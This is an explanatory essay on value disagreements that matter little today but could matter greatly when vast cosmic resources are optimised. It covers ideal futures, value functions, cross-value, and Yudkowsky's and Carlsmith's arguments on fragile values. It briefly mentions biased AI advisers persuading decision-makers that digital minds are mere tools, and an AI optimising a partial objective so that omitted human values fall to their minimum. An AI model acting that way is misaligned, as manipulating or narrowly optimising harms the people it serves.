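# Value disagreements that matter little today and greatly in a long-term future

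## Ideal futures and the resources that could be used for them

People who agree on almost every practical question today can still want very different distant futures. Philosophers who write about the long term are interested in these disagreements because, on some estimates, humanity's descendants could one day control the resources of billions of galaxies. A difference in values that changes nobody's vote today could then determine how nearly all of those resources are used.

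Two friends, Maria and Tom, vote for the same party, give every year to a charity that hands out mosquito nets, and want hens out of cages. Neither remembers a serious political argument with the other. But if each were given a galaxy, they would use it very differently. Maria would fill hers with as many happy minds as the stars could power, because she thinks an empty planet is wasted. Tom would leave his alone, because he thinks wild places have value whether or not anybody enjoys them, and that billions of untouched solar systems would be about the best thing there could be. Each would consider the other's galaxy an almost total loss. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how hard it is to reach a near-best future, describes a similar disagreement. On certain environmentalist views, the only good outcome might be to leave most of the reachable cosmos as a permanent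 nature preserve, while on other views such a preserve would waste most of the value that could have been achieved.

A person's *ideal future* is the outcome they would rank highest, by their own values, among all those that are physically achievable. Maria's galaxy is part of hers. A physically achievable outcome can be politically hopeless or very unlikely, but it can't require travel faster than light. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a less extreme notion, the "best feasible future", which they put at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. An ideal future is also not a plan, since Tom can rank his wild galaxies highest and still think it wrong to force them on Maria.

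The two disagree on one question, whether nature without minds in it has any value. An *axis of disagreement* is a question of value like this one, on which people can take different positions while agreeing on the rest. Real people usually differ on several axes at once, and the axes aren't fully independent. For example, someone who thinks animals don't count at all doesn't need a view on how to weigh animal suffering against animal pleasure. Considering the axes one at a time is a simplification, but it is hard to see how else to find out which ones matter.

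### Ends, means and numbers

Maria and Tom agree about mosquito nets because a net is a means to what each of them wants. She wants the child who avoids malaria to be happy, while he wants the child to live, even if the child grows up gloomy. Something is an end for you if you would still want it when nothing further came of it. By this test, money is only a means. Friendship is harder to classify, because some people want friends only to make life pleasant, while others think friendship is worth having even when it brings no extra pleasure. Two people can therefore both value friendship without noticing that it is a means for one and an end for the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that the main theories of what makes a life go well give fairly similar practical advice today, largely because most help consists of money, education and health, which serve nearly any end. An ideal future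 contains a person's ends and whatever is needed to sustain them, so two people who agree on every means may have ideal futures with almost nothing in common.

*Optimisation* means arranging resources so that they score as high as possible by some standard of value. A pleasant town park has some value by both Maria's standard and Tom's, but nobody has optimised it for either. Two standards that give parks nearly the same scores can give very different scores to something optimised for one of them.

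To measure how much one person loses in another's ideal future, we need a *value function*, which gives each outcome a number so that better outcomes get higher numbers and gambles can be compared. The numbers come from choices between gambles. For Tom, we set the value of human extinction at 0 and the value of his ideal future at 1. To find the value of some outcome X, we offer him a choice between X for certain and a lottery that yields his ideal future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. We adjust *p* until he is indifferent between the two. The lottery's value is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so X also has value *p*. For example, if he is indifferent between X and a lottery with a 60% chance of his ideal future, X has value 0.6.

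Measuring the value of outcomes worse than extinction requires a different gamble. Suppose Tom is indifferent between extinction and a lottery with a 90% chance of his ideal future and a 10% chance of such an outcome, Y. Then 0.9 + 0.1 × V(Y) = 0, so V(Y) = −9.

This only works for preferences that meet the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, which Moorhouse and MacAskill also adopt:

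- The person can compare any two prospects (completeness).
- If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C (transitivity).
- For any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it (continuity).
- Mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison doesn't reverse it (independence).

Some moral outlooks don't meet these conditions, most obviously those on which certain goods can't be compared. But a person can use the method without being a consequentialist, someone who thinks the right act is always the one with the best outcome. They can rank all outcomes and still hold that some acts are forbidden even when they would lead to a better one. The zero point and the unit can also be chosen freely. Tom's 0.6 and Maria's 0.6 are each a share of what that person could have had, so the equal numbers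 don't show that the two care equally.

### Disagreements about values and disagreements about facts

A disagreement is about values if it would remain even when both sides knew all the facts. Many disputes that sound like clashes of values are about what causes what. If Maria and Tom disagreed about a new nuclear power station, they might well agree once both knew its true cost, its true accident rate and what would become of the waste. But Tom would still prefer his galaxy to Maria's even if both of them knew all of physics and biology, and exactly what every creature in hers feels.

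"Facts" must mean non-moral facts here. Some philosophers think there are also moral facts, but if the test included them, every dispute with a right answer would count as factual, and the test could not separate value disagreements from factual ones. Excluding moral facts from the test does not assume anything about whether they exist.

Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware, show why the test is useful. Moorhouse and MacAskill list several reasons future decision-makers could treat such minds badly. The decision-makers might hold the wrong moral beliefs, or hold the right ones and not care. They might also act on false non-moral beliefs, perhaps because biased AI advisers had persuaded them that digital beings are mere tools, or because they found it convenient to think so. One owner might think that software feels nothing, while another accepts that it suffers but thinks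 that only human suffering counts. The two would behave identically, and both would answer "no" if a survey asked whether computer programs should have rights. But evidence that software suffers could change only the first owner's mind.

The test is imprecise because nobody knows all the facts, so applying it means guessing how people would think if they did. Religious disputes involve both facts and ends. Whether God exists counts as a question of fact by this standard, although few people expect evidence to settle it, while two people who agree that God exists can still differ over what is worth having. Learning also sometimes changes what people want. Someone who visits a slaughterhouse and comes out convinced that pigs matter may have discovered a fact about pigs or acquired a new end, and I doubt the visitor could always say which. Still, the distinction matters more for the far future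 than for next year. A civilisation able to reach other galaxies would presumably know much more than anyone does now, which should reduce disputes about facts but not necessarily disputes about ends.

### How much there is to use

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so some galaxies are too far away for anything sent from Earth ever to reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that light leaving Earth today can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls the region inside this limit the affectable universe. It holds about 20 billion galaxies (his calculation gave 17.5 billion, which he rounded up because the counts are uncertain) and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Its galaxies make up less than 5% of those astronomers can currently observe.

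Astronomers put the edge in much the same place, though they measure it by redshift, the stretching of light from receding galaxies. *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues, 2005) puts it at a redshift of 1.69, and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives about 1.8.

The reachable region loses roughly three galaxies a year, which gives little reason to hurry. Ord calculates that a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the total, and a delay of a hundred million years about 2%. Travel speed matters far more. Reachable volume grows with the cube of distance, so a civilisation limited to a tenth of light speed would get a thousandth of the matter, which is still some 20 million galaxies.

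*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) sketches a way to reach other galaxies. Automated machines take Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors orbiting the sun. The mirrors send power back to the mine, which speeds up the digging. Starting from one square kilometre of solar panels, this loop uses up the planet in about 31 years. The finished swarm then powers launchers that fire probes at every galaxy in range, each carrying a rocket for braking and a machine that can copy itself from local rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the machine weighs 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into an oak. Their cautious upper limit is 500 tonnes, based on a self-copying probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980. The launch times below show how long the swarm would have to collect sunlight to power all the launches.

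| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Galaxies in range | Launch time, 30-gram machine | Launch time, 500-tonne machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The largest of these galaxy counts is about a fifth of Ord's, and two differences account for nearly all of the gap. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, so they start from about 170 billion in the observable universe, while Ord starts from 400 billion. Their probes also lose speed as space expands, so they don't get as far as light does.

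The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known estimates of how many lives these resources could support. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he considered only the local supercluster of galaxies, with roughly 10¹³ stars. He assumed that a civilisation could get 10⁴² computing operations a second from each star and that a human mind requires 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then run 10³⁸ human lives at a time (10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷), which is also his figure for the lives lost with each century of delay in settling it. His later estimates, which cover more of the universe and its whole future, are around 10³⁵ lives if people remain biological and 10⁵⁸ if they run on computers. By comparison, a population of a billion on Earth for another billion years, with each person living a century, would total 10¹⁶ lives. The digital figures assume that a computation of the right kind is a person with a life,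 which is contested.

### Whether anyone will settle it

Large-scale space settlement is an assumption. Moorhouse and MacAskill call it "feasible, and even likely" if humanity survives, and think the first steps could come within years or decades if AI sets off an industrial explosion. Armstrong and Sandberg add that the galaxies would stay empty only if every group able to launch probes held back or was stopped, and that launching them takes few enough resources for one determined group to do it. I find this argument fairly persuasive about motives, but it doesn't show that the probes would work.

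Nobody has built any of them. Armstrong and Sandberg say the weakest parts of their design are the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. With ten times as many large dust grains, even leaving our small group of galaxies would be problematic. Ord warns that 98% of all matter may be impossible to use because it is either dark matter or thin intergalactic gas. His limits also depend on the standard account of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, and he does not consider that account settled.

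Another doubt is whether humanity will last. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, considers a model in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the whole future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, roughly what several pessimists believe about the present one, the future is worth only four centuries, and the chance of surviving a hundred centuries is about one in five billion. The usual response is that risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing. Thorstad thinks the evidence for that is poor. Ord's paper contains part of a reply, since settlements spread over many stars would be much harder to wipe out together, but people have to survive long enough to build them. Some writers think settlement would be a mistake even if it succeeded. Émile Torres, for example, expects it to leave civilisations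 in permanent fear of one another.

These doubts matter a great deal for how much effort the far future deserves now. They are a weaker objection to the claim that some disagreements would grow with resources, because that claim says only that certain differences will matter enormously if people come to control vast resources. The solar system would be enough to provide them. On Ord's figures, humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts, and the sun gives off about thirty trillion times as much.

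### What makes an axis high-stakes

A *high-stakes axis* is a dimension of value on which disagreement changes few choices today but deprives one side of most of what it values once resources are vast and optimised.

A value disagreement matters little today if few present choices depend on it. Disagreement about abortion doesn't meet this condition, because people already vote, march and change their lives over it. A disagreement can meet the condition and still affect some choices. For example, whether animals count morally affects what some people eat, but not most of their other choices.

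Value disagreements can lead to large losses at scale. Maria would lose far more in Tom's universe, which has no happy minds, than most lovers of opera or folk song would lose in a future with only the other kind of music, since they would still have nearly everything they care about. The loss can also fall on only one side. Someone who cares only about the well-being of those on Earth could let Maria have every other galaxy and lose nothing.

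Another mark of these disagreements is that real people hold both sides. This excludes conflicts with an invented being who wants all matter turned into granite spheres, even though its ideal future would be a disaster for everyone else. This mark is the hardest to check, because most people have never thought about how a galaxy should be used. They hold a position only in the sense that their existing values would commit them to one, and often even they do not know how firmly.

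## Why small differences in values become large

Maria and Tom would use a galaxy differently, but this difference has not mattered so far because most of what people can do for one another today is still to supply means that both of them want, such as health and safety. People need only so much of these, and any resources left over go to what people value for its own sake, which differs from person to person.

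This explains why disagreements appear late, but not why they would cause large losses, since two people could want different things and still be fairly content with each other's ideal futures. Whether they would be content depends on details that a few small calculations can illustrate.

### When shared means run out

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people with different moral views who each list improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists begin with curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty, so the two people can cooperate for a long time. Eventually they run out of shared items, and pursuing a near-best future by one person's values rules out a near-best future by the other's. Nobody can tell from the first items how far down the lists this split occurs.

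Theories of welfare could diverge in this way. If people had far more control over minds, the most pleasurable life might resemble uniform bliss with hardly any preferences. To someone who thinks a life goes well when preferences are satisfied, moving closer to that bliss would at some point make a life worse.

Suppose Maria and Tom each plan how the world spends a fixed budget. Both score spending on shared means (health, safety and comfort) at 100 × ln(*x*), where *x* is the number of units spent. One unit provides bare survival and scores 0, and each doubling after that adds the same amount. Maria also adds one point for every unit spent on happy minds, and Tom adds one for every unit spent on wild places. An extra unit spent on shared means adds about 100/*x* points, which is more than one point until *x* reaches 100. With a budget of up to 100 units, the two therefore make identical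 choices. Every unit beyond that goes to happy minds in Maria's plan and to wild places in Tom's.

| Budget (units) | Share spent on the planner's own end | Tom's score for Maria's plan, as a share of his best |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 34% |
| 1 million | 99.99% | 0.05% |
| 1 billion | 99.99999% | 0.00005% |

Nobody's values change between the top row and the bottom one. Tom always cared about wild places, but not enough to divert money from sick children. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue more generally that if people deliberately decide how to use the cosmos, most of it will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly.

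Such preferences needn't be moral. Someone could want two thousand years of bliss exactly twice as much as one thousand, or want galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that wealth makes people generous. They estimate that billionaires hold around $16 trillion in total, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, some 6% of that income. This counts against the hope that rich descendants will become altruists, but it does little to weaken the argument about divergence, because a private collection of galaxies is also something other people give no weight to.

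Small differences in values can still become large when people's wants are limited. Suppose ten wild galaxies were all Tom could ever want. Maria gives wild places no weight, so she has no reason of her own to leave him even ten. A bargain between them would be easy because Tom wants so little, but someone would still have to arrange it.

Present agreement may also be shallower than it looks. People who voice strange moral views face social penalties, and over time this pressure can change what they believe. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People also haven't thought about these questions for long, so their views may have had little time to diverge. Two walkers who set off from the same spot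 must still be close after 10 metres, but they could be far apart after 100 miles. Further reflection could instead bring people together.

### Why the tails come apart

Another version of the argument comes from statistics. Height helps in basketball and a fast serve helps in tennis, but the tallest players and the fastest servers aren't the best. Gregory Lewis, who posts as Thrasymachus, showed in *Why the tails come apart* (2014) that almost any two correlated quantities behave this way. On a scatter plot the points form a slanted ellipse, and because its tip is rounded, the point furthest to the right is not the highest.

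He illustrates it with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. Suppose ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence. With so few of them, probably none will be exceptionally conscientious, so their scores on the two traits will typically add up to about 4. Around 500 people will be three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about eleven of those should also be at least two above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5 or more. The richest people in this model are therefore very intelligent, but not the most intelligent.

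Scott Alexander extended the idea from sport to ethics in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He begins with surveys of happiness, in which Scandinavians come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin Americans when people report positive emotions, and Africans when people say how meaningful their lives are. Everyone who learned the word "happy" from clear cases can agree that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. But they may have learned slightly different concepts, so that one person ranks Finland above Costa Rica and another does the reverse. These two people could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never notice that their concepts differ.

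Alexander compares moral views to the train lines on a map of the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes. After West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Everyday morality is the shared stretch, where utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. Far beyond that stretch, in his deliberately absurd examples, the utilitarian covers the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer spends eternity singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

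However, diverging tails alone cause surprisingly little loss. Suppose Maria and Tom score a large pool of options, and their scores follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions) with a correlation of 0.9. If an option scores *z* standard deviations above average for Maria, its expected score for Tom is 0.9*z*. The best of a million options for her will score about 4.9, so Tom can expect 4.4 from it, against 4.9 from his own favourite. That is 90% of his best, measured from the average option. A larger pool widens the gap in points but does not change the proportion. With a trillion options, Tom can expect 6.4 from Maria's favourite and 7.1 from his own. With a correlation of 0.5, he would still get half. Lewis gives the same figure, in an example where four standard deviations on one measure predict two on the other, although he calls the 0.5 an R-square when it is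 the correlation.

Alexander replaced the ellipse with the rail map because he saw that the ellipse understates disagreement about extreme outcomes. People with the strongest grip still have strong arms, but a believer would see a universe of blissful nervous tissue as an abomination, not as the second-best outcome.

The correlation between Maria's scores and Tom's depends on which options are in the pool, so the ellipse is misleading because it treats the correlation as fixed. Suppose today's options differ a great deal in how much health and safety they provide, with a variance of 9, and only a little in what they do for happy minds or for wild places, with a variance of 1 each. If the three vary independently, the correlation is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If the pool instead contains plans for a galaxy that all provide as much health and safety as anyone could use, the variance of 9 falls to 0,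 and so does the correlation. Maria's favourite among these plans will be no better than average by Tom's standard, and worse than average if minds and wilderness compete for the same planets.

### Dividing a fixed budget

When goals compete, how much each side loses depends on how its values combine different goods. Suppose one unit of resources is divided between two goods, with *a* going to pleasure and *b* to knowledge, so that *a* + *b* = 1. Ruth cares slightly more about pleasure, and Sam cares slightly more about knowledge.

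In the simplest case, they add the goods up. Ruth's value is 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* and Sam's is 0.4*a* + 0.6*b*, where *a* is pleasure and *b* is knowledge. Each unit Ruth moves from knowledge to pleasure gains her 0.6 and loses her 0.4, so she moves everything to pleasure and scores 0.6. Sam scores her choice at 0.4, which is 67% of the 0.6 he would get if everything went to knowledge. A mild difference in weights produces opposite plans because the goods are substitutes in a sum, so enough of one makes up for having none of the other.

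Now suppose each good is worth little without the other, so that Ruth's value is *a*^0.6 × *b*^0.4 and Sam's is *a*^0.4 × *b*^0.6. A world that lacks either good scores zero for both of them. Ruth's best division is 0.6 to pleasure and 0.4 to knowledge, which she scores at 0.510. Sam scores her division at 0.470 and his own best division at 0.510, so hers gives him 92% of the value he could get. They hardly disagree, even though both are optimising as hard as they can.

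The result changes as the weights move apart:

| Weight on own favourite good | Other side's share if goods add | Other side's share if goods multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 67% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 17% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

If each person puts a weight of 1 on their own good, they give the other's good no weight, and it no longer matters how the goods combine. Zero weights therefore do the most damage. Substitutable goods do the next most, because someone who wants somewhat more of one good then chooses a plan that contains nothing else.

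Multiplying goods together is less of a safeguard when only one side leaves a good out. Suppose Ruth cares only about pleasure, while Sam's value is *a*^0.5 × *b*^0.5, where *a* is pleasure and *b* is another good. If Ruth spends everything on pleasure, Sam gets nothing, even though pleasure carries half of his weight. If he had added the two goods with equal weights, her plan would have been as good as any other to him. Sam's even split gives Ruth half of the most she could get. Needing several goods at once therefore protects people who agree on which goods matter and disagree about proportions, but not someone who values a good the other person ignores. Alexander's values seem to multiply, since he says his own morality amounts to following the Red Line and the Green Line together, which makes both Richmond and Warm Springs repugnant to him.

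*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a theorem about a machine whose objective rises with only some of the attributes of the world that the people it works for care about. If the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could raise its score by moving resources from an omitted attribute to one in its objective. The harm depends on how low that minimum is. Under the paper's further conditions, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimisation is certain to leave people below any given level of value.

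The theorem assumes that attributes compete for resources, but they don't always. A reader commenting on *On the fragility of values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide even though nobody is trying to maximise it. Moorhouse and MacAskill list things that might be good in themselves and that almost any ambitious civilisation would produce while pursuing other goals, such as knowledge, complex systems and feats of engineering. Someone who values knowledge for its own sake would therefore get some of it in a future shaped by nearly anyone's values, but probably much less than they could have had. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's analogy, a person who wants to be well read will stop buying books much sooner than one who wants to own as many as possible.

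Sometimes one unit of resources can also serve two ends. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could fill a shared society with beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good, and where one exists, *a* + *b* = 1 is too pessimistic. But they think hybrids will rarely help people whose values are linear and very specific about what is best. Similar values can even make compromise harder. Two people who both prize worship but pray to different gods can't create a hybrid good, because nobody can worship both at once, so either of them could strike a better bargain with an environmentalist.

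People care about what others want, but how much this changes their use of resources depends on how that concern combines with their other values. Suppose Maria values happy minds, Tom values wild places, and Maria adds Tom's satisfaction to her own at a tenth of the weight. Her value is then *m* + 0.1*t*, where *m* is the resources spent on minds and *t* the resources spent on wild places. She will spend everything on minds, however large her budget, because each unit spent there brings her ten times as much value. If she instead multiplies the two, as in *m*^0.9 × *t*^0.1, she will spend a tenth of her resources on wild places. And if she thinks no future is worth much unless other people's wishes shaped it, giving them no say would ruin the future by her standards as well as theirs.

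*On the fragility of values* considers a much stronger kind of concern. Let *U* be Tom's value function, and suppose Maria maximises *U* + *W*, where *W* is her own addition and always lies between 0 and 1. Departing from Tom's best outcome can gain her at most 1 in *W*, so she will never give up more than 1 in *U*. If *U* runs into the millions, that loss is almost nothing to Tom. Someone can therefore differ from Tom and still be a safe ruler for him if they adopt all of his values at full weight and keep their own additions small, but few people care about strangers that much.

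### Is value fragile?

The best-known claim that small differences in values are disastrous comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it has reliably inherited human values in detail. He was arguing against the hope that any minds that come after us will find their own worthwhile things to do.

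The argument starts from the premise that human values have many separate dimensions. Losing just one can mean losing nearly everything, though this isn't true of every dimension. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has every human value except the dislike of repetition. It finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing so. In the reverse case, a machine makes real discoveries but nobody conscious is there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky isn't sure such a machine is possible.

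He then argues that other minds would not share these values automatically. He considers human boredom an accident of evolution. Most minds that maximise something would explore just enough to find a good option and then repeat it. A mind without boredom would not notice the omission and correct it, because it would judge the correction by the values it already has. If such a mind controlled the future, nobody would be left who wanted to restore the missing value.

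The step about a single missing dimension is the most open to doubt. In terms of Ruth and Sam's budget, it requires goods that multiply. If the worth of a life is pleasure times novelty, a universe of repeated bliss is worth nothing, but if novelty adds to pleasure, that universe has lost only what novelty would have added. People's intuitions differ. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he is no fan of experience machines but would still give up a lot to have a universe full of bliss instead of one full of paperclips.

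He also passes on an objection from the researcher Katja Grace, who noted that Yudkowsky's examples of small differences are of a particular kind, in which a whole dimension is deleted. She suggested that one might equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks human, but programs trained to draw faces almost never leave off the nose. Yudkowsky has sometimes made the broader claim that slight changes to an exact description of worthwhile happiness would quickly reduce the value of the result. The budget example shows that this can't be true of every change, since shifting the weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6 reduces the value by 8% if the goods multiply.

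### From machines to other people

Carlsmith's essay turns the argument on human beings. A "paperclipper" is the standard example of an AI with alien values, a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. He asks whether people might be paperclippers to one another, and the reasoning he examines goes roughly like this:

1. Extreme optimisation for a slightly different value function tends to produce a future with almost no value by one's own.
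2. Nothing in the argument for this depends on the other party being a machine.
3. People's values, once made consistent, differ at least slightly.
4. So almost everyone's ideal future is nearly worthless to almost everyone else.

A version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, supports the opening claim. Two value functions may be correlated over familiar options, but extreme optimisation searches a far larger range, in which the correlation breaks down. The best option by the first function is then like a random pick by the second, so its expected value by the second is that of a random arrangement of matter, which for most people is close to nothing.

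Tom doesn't fit this argument well, because a random arrangement of matter is mostly rock and gas, which is roughly what he wants. He would find Maria's galaxy worse than a random one because she would use up the wilderness. More generally, the argument needs to explain when the correlation breaks down, and Carlsmith says nobody has yet done this well enough. The calculations above suggest part of the answer, which is that the correlation breaks down when the shared goods are exhausted and one side cares about something the other omits. It may hardly break down at all when both sides want the same things in slightly different proportions.

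Extending the argument from machines to people is better supported. Humans share bodies, genes and ways of learning, but as Carlsmith says, nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to keep their values aligned. Some of his friends endorse values that ruin the future in Yudkowsky's examples, and would be happy with endless repetition or with pleasant experiences that have no contact with reality. If they still held those views on reflection, they would be paperclippers by Yudkowsky's standard. Carlsmith also points to classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. The two groups read the same blogs and think in much the same style, but at the extreme one seeks bliss and the other nothingness. Selfishness is a more ordinary source of conflict. Two complete egoists, Bob and Sally, can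 agree on what makes a life good and still want different futures, because each wants pleasure and status only for themselves.

His most unsettling example is a split among people who agree that only pleasure matters. Each group might have a slightly different idea of the best pleasure and want to fill the universe with its own "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such splits are likely if there are no moral facts for people to converge on. To avoid a split, two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which sizes and types of brain produce it most efficiently, and which of an enormous range of possible experiences is best. Nobody has had most of these experiences, so shared human preferences offer little guidance.

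How much one faction would lose in the other's universe depends on how quickly it thinks value falls as experiences become less like the best one. If it considers the other's hedonium nine-tenths as good as its own per unit of energy, it loses 10%. If it considers the other's hedonium an ordinary pleasant experience, and its own a thousand times better for the same energy, it loses 99.9%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so the example shows only that complete agreement about the kind of thing that matters might not be enough to prevent a large loss.

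Carlsmith points out that if slight differences in values are fatal, a person should distrust everyone else and even their own future self, who might read a book, fall in love or get indigestion and end up with slightly different values. Only their present self would be fit to rule. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he thinks plenty of people would do far better with the universe than a paperclipper. The absurdity of the conclusion is some evidence that the original claim is too strong as stated, because changes of this sort mostly alter how much a person cares about things, as when a holiday makes someone a little fonder of the sea, and seldom make them stop valuing something entirely.

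All of this assumes that someone maximises. People mostly don't, and many would be uneasy about anyone who tried to use a galaxy to maximise something. Suppose Maria settles a thousand galaxies, decides that this is enough, and leaves the rest alone. Tom would be delighted, but someone who wanted happy minds of a slightly different kind would gain nothing unless they could use the empty galaxies themselves, because they would consider an unused star as much of a waste as a badly used one. Restraint would also have to be nearly universal, since one determined group might be enough to settle the rest, and a group that wanted to maximise something would have the strongest reason to try.

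## How to measure the distance between two ideal futures

Several of the examples so far measured loss as a share, such as the 34% of his best possible score that Tom gets from Maria's plan for 1,000 units. We can do the same for whole ideal futures. *Cross-value* is the value one person places on another's ideal future, divided by the value they place on their own, with an empty universe set at 0. If V is Maria's value function, then

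cross-value of Tom's ideal future to Maria = V(Tom's ideal future) ÷ V(Maria's ideal future).

The term was coined for this reference. Its scale comes from *No Easy Eutopia*, where Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. The ratio uses only Maria's value function, so calculating it doesn't require comparing how much she cares with how much Tom does.

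The earlier gambles used human extinction as the zero point, which suits Maria better than Tom. Extinction would leave every galaxy wild, which is close to what Tom wants, so his ideal future would score barely above 0 on a scale that starts from extinction. The other possible starting point is an empty universe, which contains nothing either person could value or object to, so for Tom it has no planets. Nobody could create such a universe, but the gambles that use it are imaginary. For Maria, who cares only about minds, the two starting points are almost the same.

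### What it means to be worth half as much

Tom's ideal future is worth half of Maria's, by her values, if she is indifferent between getting his for certain and tossing a fair coin that gives her own on heads and an empty universe on tails. If she would rather toss the coin, his is worth less than half. On this scale, an empty universe is 0 and Maria's ideal future is 1. Equal steps matter equally, so moving from 0.1 to 0.2 is as large an improvement as moving from 0.9 to 1.

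A future can be half as valuable without having half as many people or half as much happiness. If Maria's value is linear in the number of happy galaxies, a future with half as many is worth half as much to her. Someone with bounded value might score a future with a thousandth of the galaxies at 0.9 and refuse the coin toss.

Anyone who scores a peaceful, prosperous future at 0.5 must therefore consider it worse than a gamble with a 60% chance of their ideal future and a 40% chance of nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this sounds wrong for many futures that seem wonderful, but they argue that such futures often do score low.

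### Agreement, waste and abhorrence

A cross-value near 1 means that two people agree for practical purposes, even if they have different ideals. When pleasure and knowledge were multiplied together, Sam valued Ruth's preferred division 92% as much as his own, so he would gain very little by taking control from her.

A cross-value near 0 means one person sees the other's ideal future as a waste. Maria would get nothing from Tom's barren galaxies, but nothing in them would upset her either. If she couldn't have the galaxies herself, she wouldn't care whether he got them or nobody did.

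Suppose that a third person, Hal, wants to seed every suitable planet with forests and savannahs, including predators, parasites and winter hunger. If Maria thinks the animals there would suffer more than they enjoyed, she would prefer an empty universe to Hal's ideal future, so its cross-value to her is below 0, which is called abhorrence. If she considers an 80% chance of her own ideal and a 20% chance of Hal's exactly as good as an empty universe, Hal's ideal has a cross-value of −4.

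The distinction between waste and abhorrence matters most when people share. If Maria's value is linear and she divides the galaxies with Tom, every galaxy she receives is a gain. If she divides them with Hal, she needs 80% of them to do as well as she would in an empty universe. A cross-value can also fall any distance below 0, whereas someone who faces only waste can lose at most the whole of their own ideal.

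The word "catastrophe" can obscure this distinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill list outlooks from which the present world is a moral catastrophe, including opposition to abortion (there are over 70 million abortions a year) and socialism (because of extreme inequality). They mean that the world has lost a significant fraction of its potential value by these standards, and they say explicitly that they don't mean it is worse than extinction.

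A scale from 0 to 1 cannot represent a future that is worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill's value function allows negative numbers, but their simplest model does not. In that model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is about 0.03. A single low factor can make the product low. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021. That product is still positive, so if the 0.03 represents how a civilisation treats billions of tormented minds, the civilisation still scores higher than nothing at all.

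In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question session with Moorhouse, a reader objected that the essay's series assumes the future will be good on balance. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought them very unlikely or unimportant. That is fair for an essay about making good futures better, but a comparison of different people's ideals needs to include negative futures, because one person's ideal may be exactly what another most wants to prevent.

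Moorhouse also warned that a low positive score doesn't mean a world is bleak. Our own world with all its harm and pain removed might still achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, but the joy and freedom in it would be real. Maria may call a future a waste even if it contains billions of happy people, because trillions more could have existed.

### Why the two directions can differ

The two cross-values for a pair of people can differ greatly. Suppose Omar wants a humane civilisation throughout the Milky Way and doesn't mind what happens anywhere else. Maria's ideal future is worth nearly 1 to him if the minds in it live in ways he approves of, but his is worth almost nothing to her if it leaves the other galaxies empty. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's figures, an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value for someone whose value is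 linear.

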